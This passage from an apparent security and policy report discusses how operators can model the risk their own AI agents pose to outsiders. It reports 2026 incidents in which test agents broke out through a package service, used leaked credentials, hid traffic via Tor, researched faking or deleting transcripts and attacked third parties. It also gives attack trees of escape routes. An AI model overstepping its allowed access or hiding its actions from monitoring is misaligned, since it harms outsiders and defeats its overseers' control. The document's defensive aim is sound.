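The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. Reportable incidents include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a structured test. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything, which helps explain the mismatch.

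It makes little sense to waive a duty to report once a test has harmed an outsider, since reporting is a much lighter burden than a ban on testing. There is still a reasonable case for treating tests differently. Some tests need the safeguards off, and operators may search their records less thoroughly if each discovery brings a subpoena. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its records.

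### Existing duties on large developers

Some large developers already have to assess and report severe risks. California's SB 53 goes furthest on internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal-use risks.

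| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Manage catastrophic risks; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
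| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies whose system cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the prior year | Keep the ability to shut it down; report covered incidents within 15 days | Proposed |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks to assess, and applies during development as well as after release.

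The threshold for harm under these rules is high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the incidents it makes reportable involve death, injury or a catastrophe of that kind. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether this covers the OpenAI agents that researched how to fake or delete their transcripts. A break-in at a single small company would almost certainly not meet the threshold.

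None of these rules requires an ordinary operator to assess whom its agents might attack. A company that rents a model doesn't become its developer by giving it a browser and a password. The company's legal exposure comes from general law, including negligence and, in California, the rule against blaming the AI.

Congress might still override the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its two sponsors published an outline that would instead keep state laws stricter than the federal one, but a week later there was still no matching bill text.

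## Do existing frameworks and official guidance ask whom an agent might attack?

No law gives an ordinary operator a method for assessing the risk its agents pose to outsiders, so operators will probably start from official guidance or an industry checklist. The main documents recommend most of the controls an operator needs, but none clearly tells it to work out which outsiders its agents could harm.

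### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD and its five partner agencies published in May 2026, covers "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" as well as attacks on agents. That scope includes an agent that attacks a third party, but nearly all the examples of harm are losses to the organisation that runs the agent. The introduction mentions lost productivity, disrupted services, privacy breaches and security incidents, and advises organisations to assess how such scenarios "might affect operations".

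The examples without an attacker are similar. ASD illustrates an unwanted shortcut with a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts, leaving the operator with an unpatched system. A passage headed "Rogue agents" covers agents that a malicious actor has compromised, for instance by stealing credentials. OpenAI's agents would not have been rogue in this sense, because nobody had compromised them.

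Two of the recommendations come closer to addressing outward risk. In an appendix, ASD advises organisations to use only components whose risks they understand and accept, "including possible external effects and processes that it may trigger". An assessor who took "external effects" seriously would soon consider third parties, but the phrase appears in brackets in a long list, without explanation. The guidance also recommends human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as for network egress (traffic leaving the operator's environment). A person who had to approve new connections would have had a chance to stop AISI's agent, even if the operator had introduced the check only to protect its own data.

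The broadest protection in the guidance is the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This protects third parties only if the operator considers the risks to them. ASD warns against broad access "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", which most readers will take to mean their own. Looking up the cost of Australian healthcare seems low-risk by that standard, but OpenAI's model was reportedly doing this when it entered closed parts of a government website.

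The guidance also recommends using industry catalogues of known risks for threat modelling before deployment, and having an incident plan to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". Such a plan may be little help when an uncompromised agent has entered a third party's server.

### What changed after the incidents

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations back to the May guidance. It called human oversight critical, particularly where an agent might affect "sensitive information, operational systems or critical business processes". An operator could easily read that list as covering only its own information and systems, although the attack had harmed a company other than the operator. The directorate probably didn't know that Australian government websites were already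 among the victims, since OpenAI didn't notify the government until September.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further. On 4 August its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the recent incidents "a serious reminder" of the risks, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice in a blog post, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it, but there was no sign of that guidance by early December.

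Much of the May guidance concerns malicious actors who exploit agents, whereas the NCSC wrote the August advice in response to agents that had done things nobody had asked for. The May guidance tells organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, but the August advice is mainly for those that intend to give agents a lot of autonomy. It recommends that they first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and then choose controls to match.

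Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants operators to document which activities are in and out of an agent's scope, and to identify "red lines" it must not cross. It also wants them to consider the networks and services that the agent can reach indirectly. The May guidance had already recommended explicit "do-not-do" rules. The advice on indirect access is more useful, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service that they were allowed to use.

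The NCSC also encourages operators to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A company that found an unfamiliar agent in its systems could then tell whose it was. This might have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare evidence, including stolen credentials, to discover that they were investigating the same attack. But an agent can hide where its traffic comes from. AISI's agent did so using Tor, an anonymity network.

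The NCSC's advice on shutting agents down may also help outsiders. It says an operator should be able to halt its agents immediately if an incident is "detected or reported". "Reported" could include a warning from a victim, which matters because operators have been slow to notice their agents' attacks. But Turner doesn't mention any advice on how a victim could reach someone who can stop the agent.

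The August advice still has operators assess risk from their own side. As Turner describes it, organisations should add safeguards when the consequences of a failure exceed their own risk tolerance, and third parties have no say in that judgement. A company might accept the risk that its coding agent harasses a volunteer maintainer, because the maintainer would bear nearly all the harm.

In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, describes the NCSC's idea of a "blast radius" as everything an agent can touch, directly or indirectly. An operator could include third parties' systems in that radius. Heaton points out that fetching a web page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset at the other end, but his main example of harm from an agent with read-only access is a leak of the operator's private data. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* mentions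 agents with "the ability to affect third parties", but the phrase is the magazine's, not a quotation from the advice.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* shows that, even before the incidents, the NCSC's guidance told organisations to consider how a system could be "misused, manipulated or caused to behave unexpectedly", and to plan for loss of control. The August advice added some consideration of the people an agent's misbehaviour could affect.

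### Threat lists from OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, developed its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* with more than 100 experts. The last entry is "Rogue Agents". *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*, by felipepenha, summarises it as loss of control or "emergent unsafe behaviors" that take an agent outside its guardrails or design. This is broader than ASD's use of the term because it includes agents that overstep without an attacker's involvement.

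The usual examples still describe harm to the operator. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, by the security company Aikido, illustrates the entry with an agent that keeps leaking data after a prompt injection, an approval agent that lets unsafe actions through, and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. A team could work through these examples, conclude that its agents have no access to valuable data or backups, and mark the risk as low.

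MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques people use against AI systems. ATLAS is useful for inward risk, but it mainly covers cases where the AI system is the target. ASD recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, but warns in the same guidance that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss attack routes unique to agents.

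The guidance also recommends an older MITRE catalogue, ATT&CK, which covers what intruders do once they target an ordinary computer network. This may be the better starting point for assessing risk to third parties, if the assessor treats the operator's agent as the intruder. OpenAI found that its agents behaved much like human attackers, gaining higher privileges and moving from one system to another. ATT&CK can help an assessor list what an agent might do to a victim, but it doesn't help identify who the victims might be.

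The closest official concept to outward risk is the "control incident", which NIST defined with NSA and CISA in their guidance on incident readiness. An event counts as one if an agent broke its operator's limits without instruction, regardless of who was harmed. The definition covers what AISI's agent did, but an operator that adopts it would still have to work out whom its own agents could reach.

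*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by Anthropic's testing partner Irregular, draws the plainest distinction between an agent that an attacker exploits as a way in (an "attack vector") and an agent that is itself the "threat actor". Most of the official guidance covers attack vectors in much more detail than agents as threat actors.

### What the organisations involved concluded

AISI addresses the risk that a model could harm outsiders, but mainly for organisations that test models. It says evaluations should assume a capable model "may try to act beyond its remit", and their designers should limit in advance how far it could go. It also says good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. The same assumption would be sensible for a company with unattended coding agents, but AISI's advice to businesses is about defending themselves.

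Anthropic now lists "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks it must contend with, alongside theft of its models and attacks on the company by outsiders using AI. This acknowledges that its own agents are possible adversaries, but "hacking out" is only one way an agent could reach third parties. An operator that prepares only for escapes would miss cases like Anthropic's and AISI's, where the internet connection was already open.

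Anthropic asks for more complete practices from partners that run hacking tests with reduced safeguards, including a written scope and a check that the network is sealed. It says these practices don't apply to customers using safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. It is reasonable to put the strictest rules where the danger is greatest, but this leaves ordinary customers without an equivalent.

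The general lesson in OpenAI's technical report is mostly about the risk of being attacked. OpenAI writes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. It expects criminals to use groups of cooperating agents and calls this a "credible near-term threat". That is good advice for a company in Hugging Face's position, but a company in OpenAI's position needs to know what its own agents might do. The report covers this mainly in its plans for OpenAI's own research systems, where OpenAI is adding separate layers of controls so that a single failure is less likely to give an agent access to "other internal and external systems".

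One of OpenAI's recommendations could increase the risk to third parties. OpenAI urges organisations to test their defences continuously by having their own AI agents attack them. This may well be worth doing, since criminals will look for the same weaknesses. But it would give many more companies agents with hacking tools and instructions to break in, and the recommendation includes no warning that such an agent might attack the wrong target.

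During the incident, OpenAI also asked about its own exposure first. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents might have carried out the attack. Asking about its data was natural, but OpenAI was running thousands of hacking agents, so it also had reason to check which systems they had accessed.

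Some outside commentators have recognised that an organisation's own agents could attack others. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* has a section headed "The Greater Risk May Be Your Own Agents", which argues that OpenAI should have relied more on other controls once it removed the models' safeguards. Shostack + Associates advises clients on threat modelling, but the main lessons in its *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* concern over-reliance on benchmarks, treating models as human, and the volume of output that staff had to review. Its one point relevant to the risk to third parties is that the model stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands on other people's machines from there.

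### Do existing controls already cover outward risk?

A security manager could reasonably reply that none of this requires a second kind of threat model. ASD argues that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should manage their risks within established security frameworks. OpenAI writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". An agent that can't connect to a third party's server can't attack it, even if nobody considered that third party when modelling threats.

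The 2026 incidents support much of this argument. A working block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the attacks in Anthropic's and AISI's tests, and security teams have known how to build one for decades. Deciding where to apply such controls is harder, and requires an organisation to know which of its systems are dangerous.

Anthropic's security programme is the best evidence that this question matters. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. The controls were good, and Anthropic had the staff and motivation to apply them widely, but it says the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above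 all", which is where its models broke into other organisations. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission, but it may have overlooked test environments because they held none of its secrets.

The usual way of scoring risk encourages this mistake. Many organisations multiply the likelihood of an event by its impact and deal with the highest scores first. Suppose a company has a payroll agent that has a 1% chance each year of leaking records, which would cost the company £500,000. It also has a research agent with open web access, running in an empty cloud account. This agent has a 5% chance of damaging a stranger's system, which would cost the stranger £400,000 and the company £10,000 in staff time.

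| | Payroll agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss to the company | £5,000 | £500 |
| Expected yearly loss to the stranger | Not counted in this example | £20,000 |
| Total | £5,000 | £20,500 |

If the company counts only its own losses, the payroll agent looks ten times as risky as the research agent. Once it includes the stranger's loss, the research agent looks about four times as risky as the payroll agent. The figures are invented, and the payroll leak would also hurt employees, but what the company fixes first can depend on whose losses it counts.

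A careful assessment of the company's own risks would include some of the harm to strangers, because strangers can sue. But many victims will never bring a claim or win one, so the company's expected legal bill will often be smaller than the harm it causes.

Most existing controls carry over to outward risk, but some need a wider definition of impact and a few do little for outsiders.

| Existing control | Does it carry over? | Question that an inward assessment can miss |
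|---|---|---|
| Blocking outgoing traffic by default | Yes, unchanged | Who owns the systems behind each permitted destination? |
| Least privilege | Mostly | What could the agent do to outsiders without any of our credentials? |
| Sandboxing | Only if it also limits the network | Whom does the sandbox protect? |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Only if impact includes harm to others | Which actions could a stranger not undo? |
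| Logging | Yes | Could we identify and warn a victim from these records? |
| Emergency shutdown | Yes | How would a victim reach someone who can use it? |
| Filtering for prompt injection | Against hijacking, but not overstepping | What might the agent do with no hostile instruction? |
| Protecting the operator's secrets | Very little | Could the agent cause harm with public information or a guessed password? |

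When an agent attacked Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, its sandbox and separate accounts kept the operator's personal data safe. Someone assessing only the risks to the operator would therefore have found little to fix. Assessing the risks to third parties would have started with the agent's freedom to publish anything about a named person.

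## How is such a threat model built, step by step?

An operator can adapt an existing method. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026) describes a procedure for working out what known threats to AI agents mean for a particular system. Most of its steps also apply to harm to outsiders, though it was not designed for that.

### How MATRA works

An assessor using MATRA begins by mapping where the system stores data, how that data moves, and where it crosses a trust boundary. The assessor uses this map to list the assets, or things that need protection, then asks the system's owner how badly the business would suffer if someone stole, altered or blocked access to each one. The assessor then draws an attack tree for the worst outcomes and scores each outcome by its likelihood and impact.

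An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attack could succeed. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the idea with a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top, and the alternative ways to achieve it go below, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. Some alternatives have several requirements. To overhear the combination, an attacker must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. Schneier calls alternatives OR nodes and joint requirements AND nodes. A defender can defeat a joint requirement by blocking any part of it, but must block every alternative to defeat an OR node.

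MATRA rates each route as low, moderate or high in likelihood. The assessor uses the highest rating among alternative routes, because attackers tend to take the easiest one, and the lowest rating among requirements that must all be met. The assessor then combines the result with the impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

The researchers tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking platform and lets the agent answer customers' emails and query the live database. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email that make the agent send out other customers' records. The researchers scored this threat 9, and the score stayed at 9 when they put the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access, because the email and chat tools ran outside the sandbox. The score fell to 3 only when they restricted whom the agent could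 email and stripped data-carrying links from its chat replies.

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a database command that cancels the paid ones too. The scenario scored 6, or 3 if the agent could only read the database. A sandbox would not have helped, since the agent needs the database to do its job.

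These scores are the researchers' judgements about an imagined deployment, so they don't measure how well the controls work. In this example, even a sandbox closed only one route to data theft and left others that were just as easy, so an assessor has to trace each route separately.

### What MATRA leaves out

MATRA assesses "the business impact" of a compromise, so a break-in at another company counts only to the extent that it harms the operator's business. The method's source, NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, defines risk assessment more broadly, to include risks to individuals and other organisations. Its examples of harm to individuals include damage to reputation, which would cover the blog post attacking Shambaugh. For other organisations, it lists financial costs, penalties and damaged trust. It lists damage to computer systems only as a harm to the operator's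 own assets, so an assessor should add damage to outsiders' systems.

The OpenClaw study includes one group of outsiders, the developer's customers, whom a hijacked agent could trick into giving up their passwords. But it treats accidental harm to customers as not applicable, even though customers in the booking scenario receive false cancellation notices. It doesn't consider people who have no dealings with the developer.

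MATRA also has no category for an agent that oversteps. It divides threats into adversaries, whose skill the assessor rates, and accidents, which have no skill rating. Nobody directs an overstepping agent to attack, but once it starts, it can look for weaknesses as skilfully as an adversary. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models take harmful shortcuts under pressure, uses a threat model closer to the 2026 incidents. Its threat actor is the agent itself, which takes a harmful action because it is short of time or resources.

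### An example firm

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A firm with 40 programmers sells warehouse software. It gives a coding agent about 200 tasks a day, many of which involve fixing bugs in the open-source libraries its product uses. Nobody approves the agent's individual steps.

The agent has a shell (a command line) and open web access. It installs software from a package mirror, a server inside the firm that supplies copies of public packages and downloads any it doesn't already have. It also has a token, a kind of password for software, that lets it open pull requests (proposed code changes) on public projects.

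### List every way out

For each tool, the firm writes down how an agent could use it to affect someone outside.

| Tool | Obvious path to outsiders | Less obvious path |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Any address the firm's network allows | Saved logins in other programs on the same machine |
| Web access | Any website | Public services that fetch pages or pass on messages for their users |
| Package mirror | None intended | Downloads the mirror makes on the agent's behalf |
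| Pull-request token | Code proposed to public projects | Automated tests that projects run on proposed code, and emails that maintainers receive |

The package mirror needs the most attention, because OpenAI would also have described its package service as "none intended" before July. For every service the agent may use, the firm should find out what that service can reach and whether a request from the agent could make it connect there.

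Credentials also belong on the list. Turner reports that the NCSC counts access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. When the firm searches the files its agent can read, it finds an old test script containing a customer's login.

No single person is likely to know all of this. The programmers who set up the agent know its tools, and the network staff know what the mirror can connect to. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends involving both machine-learning and security specialists, because a threat model made by only one group may be too abstract to use or too narrow to anticipate new behaviour.

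### List the outsiders within reach

The firm can name some of the outsiders its agent might harm, such as the maintainers of the 30 libraries it works on and the customer in the test script. It can't name the libraries' other users or the owners of every website the agent might visit.

The firm also can't name the strangers whose leaked credentials its agent might find online, just as nobody at OpenAI could have listed in advance the Hugging Face users whose credentials its agents found. The firm can still list "people whose credentials are public" as a group, because a control that stops the agent from logging in with other people's credentials protects all of them.

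An attack could also affect outsiders who have nothing the agent wants. These include the owners of free web services, like those OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through, and companies that automatically download new packages, like the security company in Anthropic's case.

### Assume two kinds of attacker

The firm first assumes that its agent will finish each task by any route it can find. It keeps this assumption even if the agent has behaved well for months, because the firm would need nearly a year of carefully reviewed tasks with no break-in to be reasonably sure that its agent breaks into outsiders' systems less often than Anthropic's did.

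An overstepping agent's likely victims are people connected to its task. They might hold a file it needs, or maintain a project that has rejected its code.

The firm then assumes that someone has hijacked the agent. The hijacker chooses the victim, who may have no connection to the firm's work, and can start the attack through any text the agent reads, including a stranger's comment on a public project. Instructions to stay in scope may sometimes restrain an agent that oversteps on its own, but the firm shouldn't count on them once an outsider is also giving the agent instructions.

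Most existing work focuses on agents that someone else directs. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked threat modelling for "AI self-attacks" fifth among security priorities for cost-effectiveness. In these attacks, a human or another AI system directs an AI to attack the infrastructure that hosts it. Gekker and colleagues add that nearly all of this work would also help against a model that attacked without direction. That is true of defences around the host, but someone would still have to work out which outsiders were at risk.

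Either kind of agent differs from a human attacker in ways that affect the attack tree. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents can make thousands of attempts in parallel without tiring, but can't plug in a USB device or read a password in a paper notebook without a person's help. The firm can therefore leave out routes that need a physical presence, but should keep tedious ones that a human would probably abandon.

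### Draw the attack trees

The firm draws a tree for each serious harm, starting with harmful code. The ratings for each route assume the agent is already trying to cause the harm, so they describe how easy the route is, not how often an agent would choose it.

Harmful code from the agent runs on an outsider's computers (needs both):

- The code leaves the firm (any one is enough)
  - in a pull request made with the firm's token: high
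  - in a package published from an account that the agent opens: moderate
  - in a file or link sent to a maintainer through a website: moderate
- An outsider runs the code (any one is enough)
  - a maintainer accepts it without spotting the problem: moderate
  - an automated system downloads and runs it: moderate

The easiest way for the code to leave has a high rating, and the easiest way for an outsider to run it has a moderate rating. The attack needs both steps, so its overall rating is moderate.

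Schneier recommends using an attack tree to try out countermeasures before paying for them. If an employee had to approve every pull request, the rating for that route would fall to low. The overall rating would still be moderate, because the agent could publish a package or contact a maintainer instead. To lower the overall rating, the firm would also have to stop the agent from opening accounts and sending files over the web.

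The other tree covers break-ins.

The agent enters an outsider's system with a credential it has found (needs both):

- The agent finds a working credential (any one is enough)
  - on a public website or in a public dataset: high
  - in the firm's own files: high
- The agent reaches the system that accepts the credential (any one is enough)
  - directly over the web: high
  - through the package mirror: moderate

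This attack rates high overall. The firm should delete the customer's login from its test script to protect that customer, but this won't change the rating because the firm can't remove leaked credentials from the rest of the internet. It has more control over what the agent can reach. If it limits the agent to a list of permitted websites, the overall rating falls to moderate and the package mirror becomes the easiest route. Limiting the mirror to packages the firm has already approved lowers the rating to low.

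### Score the harm to outsiders separately

The firm scores each harm from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe), and keeps its own costs in a separate row.

| | Harmful code | Break-in with a found credential |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the outsider | 3 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing it | 3 | 3 |
| Time before anyone notices | 2 | 3 |
| Cost to the firm | 2 | 1 |

Harmful code gets a 3 for harm because a popular library could pass it on to thousands of users. It also gets a 3 for difficulty of undoing because the maintainers could withdraw the code but not recover passwords it had already stolen. A pull request is public and carries the firm's name, so somebody would probably notice the harmful code within days. A break-in could go unnoticed for months, like those in Anthropic's tests.

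If the firm counted only its own costs as the impact, MATRA's matrix would score harmful code 4 and the break-in 3. If it counted harm to the outsider instead, both would score 6.

The firm shouldn't add the rows into one total, because each calls for a different response. If a harm is hard to undo, the firm needs a control that acts before the agent does, since an alert afterwards would come too late. The firm also has to look for harms that are slow to come to light, because it can't rely on victims to complain. Its staff have an interest in giving low scores for harm to strangers, so it would help to have an open-source maintainer check the scores.

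### Assign a control to every branch

Each route in the trees needs at least one control, and the firm should record what each control depends on.

| Route | Control | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | An employee approves each one | Permissions on the code-hosting site |
| Package, file or link sent over the web | The agent can read permitted sites but submit nothing | Web gateway |
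| Found credential used over the web | The agent can reach only permitted sites | Web gateway |
| Any path through the package mirror | The mirror supplies only approved packages | Package mirror |
| Any use of a found credential | An alert when the agent logs in with a credential that the firm didn't issue | Network logs |

This puts two separate controls on an agent that finds a credential and uses it over the web. But to save money, the firm runs the web gateway, the package mirror and the network logs on the same server. An agent that took control of that server could get past both controls and delete the evidence.

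### Why controls must be independent

Suppose that each of three controls fails to stop one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, the probability that an attempt gets past all three is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. If all three depend on the same server and fail whenever it does, about one attempt in ten gets through, the same as with a single control.

Even a small shared weakness matters a great deal. Let *s* be the probability that the shared server fails and takes all three controls with it. Let *q* be the probability that any one control fails by itself while the server is working. The share of attempts that get through is then

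*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*³

Suppose the server fails in only one attempt in 50, so *s* is 0.02. For each control still to fail one time in ten overall, *q* must be about 0.082. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.0205, or one attempt in 49, that all three controls fail together. That is about 20 times the probability with independent controls, and nearly all of it comes from the server. If the firm halved *q* by improving all three controls, they would still fail together in about one attempt in 50. Moving the gateway and the logs to separate servers would help much more.

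In the Hugging Face case, according to OpenAI, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls, a second layer, blocked it. The agent then got around them through the package service, which those controls allowed it to use. OpenAI now recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for each security objective. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

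Controls can also share a weakness even if they run on separate servers. If the firm uses the same AI model to write code and to check it for signs of an attack, the model may make the same mistake in both tasks. METR had a similar problem when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the transcripts.

One in 1,000 is also a best case, because the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. An agent that finds a gap can use it again, and can tell other agents about it if they share a workspace. Even a gap that was hard to find may then let through nearly every attempt until somebody closes it.

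A simple check is to ask, for each shared service, which controls would still work if an agent took it over. For the firm's server, only the approval of pull requests would still work.

### Have an agent test the controls

Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before a hacking test begins. The model first examines the configuration for flaws and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and there is no internet connection. Ideally, the exercise runs inside a second sandbox, so that an escape leads only into another closed environment. Anthropic recommends running this check at length, because some tests run hundreds or thousands of times and a rare gap may not show up in a few attempts.

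The example firm can do a smaller version in a sealed copy of the agent's environment, with an imitation public project and an imitation outside company whose login appears on one of the pages. The firm tells the agent to try each route in the attack trees and records which controls hold. It should also give the agent some ordinary tasks, after checking that they can be solved, to see whether the agent tries any of these routes without being told to.

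The firm learns more from these results about its controls than about the agent's behaviour. If the agent tries hard to get through the mirror and fails, the firm has some evidence that the mirror is secure. If the agent ignores the planted login, it may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", in which training has given an agent subtly wrong goals, and argues that no test before deployment can detect it. That is true mainly by definition, because the survey uses the term only for agents that behave correctly in tests and differently in use. Tests have found many agents that were less careful, including those in AISI's simulated challenges. But a clean result can't rule out an agentic insider threat, which is another reason to rely on controls that work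 whatever the agent intends.

The firm should repeat the tests regularly. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Someone might let the mirror fetch a new type of package in March and give the agent a second token in April, and neither change would look dangerous by itself.

### Name an owner and the events that reopen the assessment

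The NCSC recommends that named people or groups be responsible for an agent's activity. The firm picks its head of engineering, who can take a tool away from the agent without asking the team that uses it. The owner needs that power to reduce risks as well as record them.

The owner reopens the assessment when the firm changes the model, adds a tool, gives the agent more autonomy or removes a safeguard. Gekker and colleagues say that new abilities such as changing live systems, using outside services and creating further agents should lead to a formal review. One decision can make several of these changes at once. For example, switching to a cheaper open-weight model on the firm's own machines would change the model and also remove a safeguard, the filters on the developer's servers.

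How much to redo depends on the change. A new tool adds paths, outsiders and branches to the threat model. A new AI model doesn't change the paths, but the firm should repeat the supervised tests, since a more capable model may get through a control that stopped the old one. More autonomy mainly affects how long an attack could go unnoticed. NIST advises recording what prompted each update, which would also help the owner see whether small changes are adding up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants operators to check regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate, so the firm should schedule a review even if nothing seems to have changed.

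The organisation should also reopen the assessment when a control fails, even if no outsider was harmed. Agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package service on 26 June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weak points it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different flaw in the same service to reach the internet. In a fresh assessment, OpenAI might have considered whether agents that had just taken over the service should still have access to it. It removed the service from that research environment only after the attack on Hugging Face.

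### What the method can miss

An attack tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. Schneier suggests having another person add to the tree, and repeating this over several months if necessary, but he accepts that people will still forget some attacks. Agents make omissions more likely because they can combine weaknesses that look harmless individually. MATRA reports testing its method only on a single agent and says that it may need extending to groups. The routes by which agents pass messages or credentials to one another would need their own branches.

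The likelihoods are guesses, and NIST calls them scores based on evidence, experience and judgement, without claiming that they are statistical probabilities. Its scale for events without an adversary rates something that happens one to ten times a year as moderate, and less than once in ten years as very low. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, the example firm's 200 daily tasks would lead to about three break-ins a year, which is moderate. If the firm's agent were a hundred times less likely to attack, there would be one in about 32 years, which is very low. Nobody has the data to say which rate is closer to the truth. The firm can reasonably use its ratings to decide which route to close first, but not to tell its board or an insurer how likely an attack is.

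MATRA's rules can also understate risk. Suppose an agent has three routes to the same harm, and each has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, but MATRA takes the highest rating, so it rates the three together no higher than one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the whole set of routes as well as the easiest one. Their impact rule can overstate risk, because it gives each scenario the worst impact from any threat source. The mistaken cancellations therefore scored 6, although the study rates accidental damage to the database as moderate. With a moderate impact, the score would have been 4.

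Unknown flaws are harder to deal with. OpenAI could not have listed the flaws in its package service, because even the software's developer didn't know of them. An assessor can still add a branch to the tree that reads "an unknown flaw in the package mirror", and work out what an agent could reach through it. The assessor will have to guess how likely such a flaw is, but the consequences are often clear enough. If the example firm's mirror can connect to the whole internet, one unknown flaw could give the agent the same access. The firm can't prove that no such flaw exists, but it can check which packages its agent has used over the past year, load those onto the mirror, and disconnect the mirror from the internet.

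## What should an agent be able to reach?

The example firm can disconnect its package mirror from the internet, but its agent still has to use other people's systems to read documentation and propose fixes to public projects. The firm needs to decide which systems the agent may reach, what it may do there, and whose credentials it may use.

### Network access

The usual starting point is to deny egress by default. A gateway between the agent and the internet drops every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends this where possible, with an allowlist for the connections a task requires.

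An allowlist protects everyone whose systems aren't on it. Anthropic's research model could not have scanned 9,000 targets if it had been limited to ten websites. But an allowlist does little for the sites an agent is allowed to reach, and almost any coding agent would be allowed to reach GitHub. It would probably not have stopped AISI's agent from proposing malicious code there.

A proxy can control an agent's access more finely than an allowlist by checking what each request would do at the service receiving it. For example, it can let the agent download code from GitHub, block it from opening an account, and hold a pull request until an employee approves it. The NCSC suggests such proxies where an allowlist gives too little control. They take more work, because the proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic and somebody has to write rules for each service.

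Even an agent that can only read pages can harm the site it reads. Cable and colleagues found agents trying to exploit flaws in websites while looking for data, and such an attempt can look much like an ordinary page request. Reading a stored copy of a page is safer because the agent's request never reaches the site. OpenAI now limits its high-risk research workloads to a cached service, but it may, case by case, let other workloads fetch live pages through the same service.

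| What the agent can use | Whom this protects | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The open internet | Nobody | Attack any system it can find |
| An allowlist of sites | Everyone not on the list | Post, register or attack on the permitted sites |
| A proxy that checks each operation | Also the permitted sites' users, from unapproved posts and messages | Probe the permitted sites with requests that look harmless |
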